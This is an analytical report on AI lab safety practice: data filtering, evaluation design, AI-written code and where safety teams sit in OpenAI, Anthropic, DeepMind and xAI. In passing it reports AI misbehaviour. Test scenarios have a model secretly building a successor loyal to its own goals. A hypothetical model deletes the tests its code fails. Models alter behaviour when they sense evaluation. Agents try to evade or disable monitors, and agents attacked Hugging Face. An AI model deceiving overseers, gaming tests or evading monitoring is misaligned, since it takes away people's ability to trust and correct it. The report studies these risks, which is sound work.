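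The experiment compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so it doesn't show whether filtering works better than a safeguard added after training. Chen and colleagues left retraining to future work. They also found that a classifier can score well on tests but filter poorly in practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best of their six classifiers at sorting artificial examples. But when they used it as a second check on real documents, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than it would have had without any filtering.

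Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has since explained on X why the company decided that filtering was the wrong approach to chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that narrow filters had little effect and that broad ones would probably have to remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen requests and answers. Wei gave no figures, and the company has a commercial interest in a model that scientists will pay for, but it did try filtering before rejecting it.

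Part of the disagreement may come from how each team filtered. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much and, in the milder version, replaced the removed material with harmless science. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which no useful ability fell significantly. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering has potential but may be sensitive to such details.

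Several groups are trying to remove hazardous knowledge from models without losing as much useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data, since a mostly harmless document may contain only a few dangerous phrases. The researchers tried to keep a model ignorant of medicine while it learned biology. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Another approach confines the hazardous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public model and keep a complete version for vetted users.

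*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a third option, in which the model learns the hazardous material but reveals it only after a special marker that the company's servers add. This preserves everything a scientist might want, but the model still has the hazardous knowledge, and the paper acknowledges the risk if someone gets around the marker.

### When removing bad text backfires

The strongest evidence against early filtering comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The Harvard team trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the data. The team trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

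As expected, models trained on more 4chan data wrote more toxic text without correction, but they were easier to correct. The table gives toxicity scores on prompts about demographic groups. Scores range from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
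| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has read little toxic text represents toxicity with much the same internal activity as unrelated ideas, so steering away from toxicity disturbs those ideas too. More toxic examples would make the idea of toxicity more distinct and easier to target. They saw this happen in a tiny artificial model. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on 4chan.

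Stronger steering doesn't explain the benefit. Strong steering brought the clean model's score down to 19.82 but raised its error in predicting ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88. The model trained with toxic data scored better, at 16.25, with an error of only 2.65.

This has limits. Once toxic text passed 10% of the data, the steered models became more toxic again. The improvement from ordinary fine-tuning was under two points. The uncorrected model is also worse, which matters if a company publishes the weights, because users can then leave out the correction.

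In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue for early intervention, but they found much the same thing. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different data, gave them safety training, and then trained them further on school maths problems. Just after the safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. After the maths training, the model with ordinary pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the second model never learned to recognise what it was supposed to refuse.

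Adding material worked better than removing it. The researchers rewrote unsafe text to explain its context and dangers, which reduced compliance to 33.6%. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and lessons about why certain behaviour is harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Finally, they tagged unsafe passages during pretraining and had the model avoid continuations likely to earn the tag, which reduced compliance to 8.4%. It was about 30% when they introduced the tags only during fine-tuning.

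The last two figures are the paper's most direct comparison of early and late safety training, although the early model again saw far more tagged text. Some of the researchers also worked at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

Removing text worked for O'Brien and colleagues but not for Maini and Li. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the developer wants to prevent knowledge or a tendency. Facts about a virus are precise and come from a few documents, so a model that hasn't read those documents doesn't know them. A model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere because it requires no particular fact, and the model may need to have seen such a tendency to resist it.

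They call this speculation, but it fits the results. When they tested the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtering did not consistently protect against retraining. A direct test would remove both kinds of text from the same training data, which none of these experiments did.

An older result suggests that filtering out toxic training data can have little effect on a model's ability to recognize toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing the most toxic text, about 9% of a dataset, cut a model's toxic output by about 18% but its ability to identify toxic text by only 1%. Li and colleagues argue that even a model that can identify toxicity may be hard to correct.

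A lab that followed their advice would have to decide before pretraining how much toxic text to include and which correction to apply later. Their finding is therefore evidence against cleaning the data without considering later stages, but not evidence for leaving safety until the end.

### How early is early enough?

Films, novels and research papers contain many machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about such machines makes models more likely to act like them. They generated documents in which an AI made the right choice in a high-stakes situation, and added enough of them to make up about 1% of the training data. Then they gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model had to choose between building a successor that followed its developers' goals and building one that secretly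 followed its own.

The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced that to 31%, and adding the good examples reduced it to 9%. The improvement extended to questions based on textbooks, for which the team had written no documents, where the figure fell from 40% to 6%. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions but made no difference on the second.

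All the models then went through the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, so post-training did not erase the effect of the earlier data. Oddly, the model trained on accounts of misbehaving AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, as Li and colleagues' explanation would predict.

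The good examples also worked when they were added late in training. After post-training, a model that had seen the documents throughout its earlier training made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of that training. A lab could therefore try this on a model it already has.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that the best time to start depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, the safest models before fine-tuning were those that began seeing safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and a model trained only on safe data was the least safe. When the model used its tags to avoid unsafe continuations, starting as early as possible worked best.

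Tice and colleagues' result is promising but easy to overstate. Their test had models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. The models were too weak to attempt such tasks. The post-training was also a weak comparison, because its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and power. A lab would presumably train for the problem it wanted to fix. The good examples also didn't stop a model that had learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour from misbehaving more widely. The study isn't fully independent of *Deep Ignorance*, since Kyle O'Brien worked on both and both used the same ordinary model.

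### The cost to general ability

O'Brien and colleagues spent under 1% of their training computation on filtering and found no loss of performance on subjects unrelated to biology. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, programming, general knowledge or harmless science, though their maths results were too erratic to support a conclusion. Korbak and colleagues' tagged models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tasks but worse at writing code. In the same study, filtering reduced performance more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

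Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples lowered their models' average score across seven tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, which they call minimal. Accuracy fell further on some tests when the examples appeared throughout training, from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Each version was trained only once, so nobody can say how much of those drops was chance. Adding the examples late lowered scores less, by about 2 points on average.

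A safer model may also refuse too much. *Safety Pretraining* is inconsistent about this. It mentions a modest loss of helpfulness in its introduction but reports no loss in its test of harmless requests that sound harmful.

These figures probably understate how much specialists lose. A general test has few questions that only a virologist could answer, so a filter could remove much of what virologists need while barely changing the average score. Wei's objection is about that loss, and the published benchmarks can't settle it.

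### Which hazards justify starting early?

The case for building safety into training is strongest for dangerous factual knowledge in models whose weights a company plans to publish. Such a model's safeguards must survive retraining, and data filtering has survived more of it than safeguards added after training. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

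Outsiders can't tell how well that worked. Several labs have mentioned filtering, but as of August 2025 none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the labs are "incredibly secretive" about it.

It is also unclear whether filtering works at frontier scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites a result in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the possibility that larger models might need much heavier filtering, because they learn more from each document and can sometimes work out facts that no document states.

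For a model that stays on the company's servers, filtering the training data works better as an extra layer of protection than as the main defence. The company can screen requests, and a model that can search the web may find the information that was filtered out. Filtering still offers some protection if someone steals the weights or gets past the screening.

Toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests call for a different approach early in training. Three separate teams, using small models, got better results by training on harmful text than by removing it, provided that they labeled it, explained it or corrected for it later. A lab that only deletes such text may make its model harder to correct.

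There is less evidence on deception and power-seeking. Adding good examples late in pretraining takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but nobody has shown that it changes how a capable model behaves when it has real tools and an incentive to cheat.

Filtering is harder for cyberattacks than for biology, and none of these experiments tested it on cyberattacks. To write reliable code, a programming model needs information about how software fails, so removing that information would damage the product far more than removing virology would. The experiments also didn't test whether training data helps keep a model inside its sandbox. To contain a model, labs still depend mostly on how their engineers build the sandbox and what they let the model access.

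## How do labs organise engineering around research?

The engineers who filter training data and build sandboxes often use the same code and machines as the people making models more capable. At OpenAI and Anthropic, many researchers and engineers share a job title, "member of technical staff", which Bell Labs used long before. Google DeepMind has traditionally hired research scientists and research engineers under separate titles, though both work on the same projects.

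A research engineer's job can be broad. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024) reports that OpenAI advertised for research engineers to rebuild the team who would both train AI models and work with outside partners. Safety testing calls for a similar mix of skills. In October 2024, Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing at Anthropic, launched a thousand copies of a model from his laptop, each instructed to break into a simulated target. He then examined how one copy was looking for a weakness. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes this as one of thousands of tests that his group, the Frontier Red Team, ran that month.

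Before a large training run, researchers train small trial models, which cost far less. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of data. A trial with a tenth of each therefore needs about a hundredth of the computation, so a team can test about a hundred ideas for the price of one full run. By 2020 OpenAI had a team called Foresight that trained models with increasing amounts of data and computation to see how far their abilities would grow, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021).

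### Who gets the computing power?

Each of those trials needs chips that could be serving customers or training something else. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock market listing. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, compared with about 50% a year earlier.

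Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", and each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. So the company gave up a lot of immediate income to keep its researchers supplied with compute. A research-first company would do that, but so would an ordinary business that expected to lose its customers without a better model next year.

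Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. The 66% also combines very different uses, including training the next model, studying how to make it safe, and letting sales staff use Claude. Outsiders can't tell from it how much computing power safety researchers received, or compare it with the equivalent figure for OpenAI, which has filed confidentially for a listing.

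OpenAI's priorities are easiest to see when it drops a project. In 2025 Altman told staff to abandon "side quests", and the company has since given up Sora, its video generator, partly to free computing power for its main products. It also broke up a new robotics division a few months after launching it.

### Why OpenAI dissolved its robotics team

OpenAI has closed two robotics teams, saying each time that a more general approach had become more promising. The first team taught a mechanical hand to handle objects in simulation, varying their friction and weight so that it could cope with real ones. In October 2019 OpenAI reported that the hand could solve a Rubik's Cube in 20% to 60% of attempts, after the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. A year later the company ended the work. VentureBeat reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, blamed a shortage of data and said OpenAI would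 probably have continued if it had been a robotics company.

OpenAI started hiring for a robotics team in 2024, and Altman launched it publicly as OpenAI Robotics in mid-2026, with 19 job openings. OpenAI disbanded the team 166 days later, according to the Chinese technology writer 宋 (2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. Fortune first reported the news on 13 November. The researchers moved to the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the applied and hardware staff moved to Applied, the larger organisation under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

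*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company described the move as an attempt to speed up robotics, not abandon it. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers expected to build on models like Sora, which has to capture something of how objects move in order to make realistic videos. Then they found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem.

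Some independent evidence supports this view. In a simulated test by Nvidia, an agent built on Astra succeeded in 74.8% of object-handling tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialised robotics model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). Astra did that well only inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Without Codex, 宋 reports, its success rate was 66.3%, still above the specialised model's.

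A robot that fails a quarter of the time in simulation is far from ready for factory use. Shi also points out that large language models are slow and run on distant servers, so he still sees a place for small models on the robot itself. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who has a stake in the question because he runs a robotics company, argues that firms with robots already at work have experience and data that the AI labs lack.

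Money may also have influenced the decision. Shao reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. A company under that pressure has an extra reason to believe that one model can do everything. The research and financial arguments both favoured the reorganisation, so it doesn't show which OpenAI would follow if they conflicted.

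Merging the team gives roboticists direct access to the strongest models, and improvements in those models may help robots without anyone planning it. But robotics projects now probably have to compete with programming and mathematics for the same chips and attention. OpenAI made a similar case for distributing the work of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, among existing groups. According to CTech, the company described this as integrating safety more deeply.

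### From research result to product

The robotics staff went to two different places because research and products have different standards of success. A hand that solves a Rubik's Cube in one attempt out of three is a remarkable research result, but it is too unreliable to sell. OpenAI's 2026 robotics job advertisements focused on this gap. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, a capable model can choose an action, but the machine has to repeat it reliably.

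Language models need the same kind of handover. If researchers find a way to train a programming model to finish long tasks more often, product engineers still have to make it fast and affordable, connect it to customers' tools, and find out how it handles vague instructions. If they learn about a fault only from complaints, they may repair it in a hurry and cause another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends evaluations to avoid this, because a team can rerun them after every change and see what broke before users do.

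A shared set of evaluations gives researchers and product engineers a common definition of "working". Safety staff can add tests that each new version must pass as routinely as it passes tests of speed. These tests protect users only if a bad result can hold up the handover to product engineers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's account of its own process, describes safeguards work as covering a model's whole life, starting with the policy on how people may use it.

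### One safety evaluation, from design to report

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a guide to building safety evaluations. Most of its advice would be familiar to anyone who tests software or runs surveys. According to the guide, when Anthropic calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that good evals are hard to build.

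One of the guide's examples concerns romance scams, in which a criminal pretends to love someone to get their money. A user who asked for help with such a scam would probably get a refusal, so the user instead describes a recently widowed relative who hopes to meet a financially secure partner, and asks a series of questions that each seem harmless. Applying the guide's recommendations, as reported by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, to this example gives a fair idea of the work involved.

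The team starts by writing down exactly what it wants to know. The question has to be specific enough to test, such as "Does the model help plan a romance scam when the purpose emerges gradually?" rather than "Is the model safe around fraud?" The team also has to decide whether it wants to know how a model behaves or whether some change, such as a new round of training, improved its behaviour. To measure the effect of a change, it needs to run the same test on the model with and without that change.

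Specialists in measurement then work with people who know the subject. For a romance scam, these might be a psychologist and a fraud investigator, who know how real scammers talk and what advice would help them. The team also has to define a good answer. The model should still help a real widow write a dating profile, so the team includes innocent conversations as well as criminal ones and counts a needless refusal as a failure. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic gives the same advice to applicants for its wellbeing grants.

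A second AI model plays the user and bases each question on the previous answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time, as it would with a real scammer. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives a single inappropriate answer. This is a much harder test than a single question. A model that answers badly 2% of the time would fail about 18% of ten-answer conversations, if the answers are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

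People can't read thousands of conversations, so another model usually grades them. Known faults of these graders include overlooking harmful details, preferring longer answers, and favouring models from their own company. A grader might pass a usable scam script because it includes a warning about fraud. The team therefore has experts grade a sample and checks how often the model agrees with them. Agreement can be low. When Anthropic tested how well a model judged proposals for safety research, a different and perhaps harder task, the model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

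Finally, the team reports the result with its uncertainty and enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. Suppose the old model failed 18% of 200 conversations and the new one failed 14%. With so few conversations, each figure could easily be off by 5 points, so the team can't yet say the new model is safer. It would have to run more conversations or report that the result is inconclusive.

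A well-built test can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes noticed they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, but admits that its measures of this awareness are imperfect and that models may notice more often than it can detect.

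A sound measurement also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from June 2025, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI judged that existing biology tests provided no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Epoch still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards, because the tests made such risks plausible.

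Anthropic wrote in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many evaluations were poor indicators of capability or safety. Three years later, its evaluation method is much more detailed, but Anthropic still designs most of the tests used to judge it.

### When the model does the engineering

Engineers at Anthropic now write little of the company's code themselves and spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Anthropic says in its amended filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Code volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data, and automates evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

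Anthropic was trying to impress investors with these figures, though it could face legal trouble if they were false. The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress, because a model can write long programs where short ones would do. Anthropic also calculated that Claude's internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, since April 2026. The internal use probably costs Anthropic far less than that, because serving customers costs it only about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue.

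Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The rated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a good reason to treat the figures cautiously.

The amount of code has grown so much that an engineer would need 45 times as long to review all of it as carefully as in 2024. People must therefore read less of it, or read it less closely, and rely on Claude to check its own work. That may be fine for ordinary mistakes, which a second reading often catches, but it offers less protection against a fault that every copy of the model shares, such as a tendency to rig tests.

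This also changes what research-first means. A lab used to be limited by how many experiments its staff could program. If models can program nearly all of them, the main limits become computing power and the judgment of the people who choose what to try. Anthropic says each version of Claude helps build the next, and it expects the computing power it devotes to internal use to keep speeding up its work.

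Anthropic also warns about that loop in the filing. It says it could soon reach what its safety framework defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, though it bases this on internal estimates and expectations about future models, not on current models. Its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. It also doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

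### Does a research culture make labs safer?

Safety researchers inside a lab can test a model months before its release and compare versions from different stages of training. In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable the monitors. Researchers without access to the company's records could have simulated similar incidents, but they would not have been able to study the real ones.

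A team used to comparing versions, repeating results and reporting uncertainty is less likely to accept a good safety score without checking it. Staff may also know more than the public about what their company has promised. Anthropic shares its full Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version.

Research environments can be more dangerous than products. Researchers sometimes switch off customer safeguards to measure what a model can do, and testing a model's hacking ability requires giving it hacking tools. Ryan reports that after Anthropic's models caused incidents in 2026, the company temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. These controls are sensible, but Anthropic tightened them only after the incidents.

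Labs' written rules also tend to be weaker for models that only staff use. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, objected that Anthropic's compliance framework for frontier models contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also criticised its heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as aggressive filtering for biological risks. That is a fair response to the charge that Anthropic won't make sacrifices, but it doesn't address the complaint about internal rules. If Claude does a growing share of the research, those rules will cover more of its work.

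A research culture also tends to reward what researchers can measure. A better score on a programming test is easy to see, and it helps the company sell its model and build the next one. A safety project may end with the finding that nobody knows whether a method works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI and a claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. In a company with that plan, extending a safety evaluation by two weeks delays all the work that follows it.

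Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for labs. He told Mint in 2024 that without hard constraints, people can easily persuade themselves that they need to cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race. He benefits if labs take this warning seriously, because they are his customers. But the danger is real for any team that merely weighs safety against usefulness, like the one that switched to design A. Such a team can use careful experiments to measure how much risk it is taking and still choose to continue.

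## Where do safety staff sit, and does it matter?

Whether a lab cuts a test short depends partly on who decides and whom they report to. Some labs have a separate safety team with its own leader, some put safety staff inside the research organisation, and some have no dedicated team because they consider safety everyone's job. Most labs mix these arrangements.

Suppose a programming model starts deleting tests that its code fails during post-training. Researchers watch the training run every day, but a separate safety team sees only the copies of the model they hand over, so it may not find out for weeks. Once it knows, it is well placed to object, because nobody judges its manager on the launch date and its members can compare the fault with ones they have seen in other projects. But the team can't stop the work unless the company has given it that power, and researchers who see it as an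 obstacle may tell it as little as possible.

Safety staff who work inside a research team would probably notice the deleted tests the same day. They know the scoring code and can fix it themselves. But the manager who decides whether to stop the run also answers for the model's progress, and probably writes their performance reviews. These staff also tend to know one project well, so somebody else has to notice if three projects share the same fault.

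Where safety is everyone's job, an engineer who spots a problem doesn't have to find the right department. This can work if any engineer may halt a training run, as workers on some car assembly lines can stop the line. Otherwise, each engineer may assume a colleague has already reported the problem, and everyone who could object is also trying to launch the model. Nobody is responsible for combining the separate warnings.

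Safety staff usually own shares in their company, so none of these arrangements makes them fully independent. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI could be valued at up to $1 trillion when it lists on the stock market.

### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI has tried more of these arrangements than any other lab. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team, under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control future AI systems much smarter than people. By December it had three safety groups, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Alongside Superalignment, Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, and Preparedness assessed models for danger. The three groups replaced a trust and safety division whose head had left that summer.

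OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as OpenAI adds computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and its supply doubled every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026, and the team's full 20 units would be 2.5% of them.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. He soon joined Anthropic,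 a competitor, but he had seen OpenAI's decisions firsthand as an executive there.

The Superalignment team had about as much formal standing as a safety team could hope for, including a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but it still depended on other executives for chips. A team that has to ask for computing power for each experiment isn't very independent, wherever it sits on the organisation chart.

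The losses went beyond the team's leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August. He described those who left as "individually giving up", not leaving together. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and was counting from outside, so the figures are approximate.

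OpenAI has since broken up two smaller groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that after Miles Brundage, the head of AGI Readiness, left in October 2024, his economists moved under the chief economist and the rest of the group went to other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment early in 2026 and reassigned its seven employees. The Platformer writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

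OpenAI's closure of Superalignment mattered more than its closure of Mission Alignment because it ended a research programme with its own promised resources. Mission Alignment's job was to promote the company's mission, not to test models. News reports often list these closures together, as if the teams had done the same work.

### Moving safety under research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

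Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company was training models faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. He also said that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026).

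The strongest reason for putting safety staff inside research is that they can act early. It also helps that Glaese came from alignment, not from a product team. But OpenAI's own schedule caused the coordination problem that Chen described, and the company could also have reduced that problem by releasing models less often.

Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Its writer thinks the reporting line matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. If Glaese does report to Chen, the two executives who can settle a disagreement between safety staff and researchers about a launch are both also responsible for research. They might still choose safety, but this structure gives them a reason not to.

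Gizmodo compared the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders to that of the drummers in Spinal Tap, a fictional rock band that keeps losing them. But it acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster, and suggested that a young industry may still be learning where safety checks belong.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

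In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The company called this part of a "streamlining process" before its listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead the team, stayed at OpenAI to focus on the implications of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

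OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom OpenAI now called its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the story.

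The two accounts agree that different people lead the biology and cybersecurity work, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro's move from running the whole team to working on one of its subjects fits the Financial Times account better. OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described early evidence that an upcoming model might meet the framework's Critical threshold. This supports OpenAI's account but doesn't settle the question, because a company can keep a policy after dissolving the team that carried it out.

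Constantin's article originally concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI says Jain has it, though she also runs the rest of safety systems. Having the whole picture matters because some dangers involve more than one specialty. For example, a model might be fairly good at hacking, able to work unsupervised for a day, and have access to the code that trains its successor. A cybersecurity specialist and a specialist in self-improvement might each judge it just below their own threshold. Somebody has to notice that the combination is worse than either finding alone, and have enough time to act on it.

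A central team doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in mid-July, when Preparedness still existed by either account. The attack came within days of the news that safety was moving under research, so the move is unlikely to have caused it.

Wherever OpenAI's safety staff sit, the team that tests a model can advise against its release but can't prevent it. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's executives accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed an open letter to the advisory group and the board committee, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.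 OpenAI's training pauses in August show that someone at the company can stop work, but they don't show that a safety team can.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic describes safety as part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", but it also has specialised groups, including the Frontier Red Team and a team for research on safeguards. Its scaling policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees compliance with the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models well and had enough authority for people to listen to him, but he was also responsible for making research succeed, as Glaese and Chen are at OpenAI.

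People inside such a structure still feel pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" in a farewell note.

Google DeepMind has dedicated safety researchers, and committees outside the research teams also review projects. In a 2025 post about its preparations for AGI, the company described two councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects. Its chairs were the chief operating officer and a senior director of responsibility. Neither chair was running a model's training, which should help when a review is inconvenient, but both worked for the company and needed it to do well.

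xAI is the closest example of a lab without a dedicated team. Former employees told The Verge in February 2026 that its safety organisation was dead, while Elon Musk defended making safety everyone's job. The two statements are compatible, since a company that gives everybody responsibility for safety might well let its safety department disappear. They disagree about whether the work still gets done. The former employees had left and may have had grievances, and Musk had a company to defend.

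Musk could reasonably argue that a safety department without power can reassure outsiders while changing nothing, and that other engineers may do less because they think the department is handling safety. But safety policies require specific tasks. xAI's own framework, for example, covers misalignment or loss of control. Somebody has to design a test for that, run it on each model and tell an executive if the result is bad. Those tasks are easy to postpone when nobody is responsible for them.

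### How many people work on safety?

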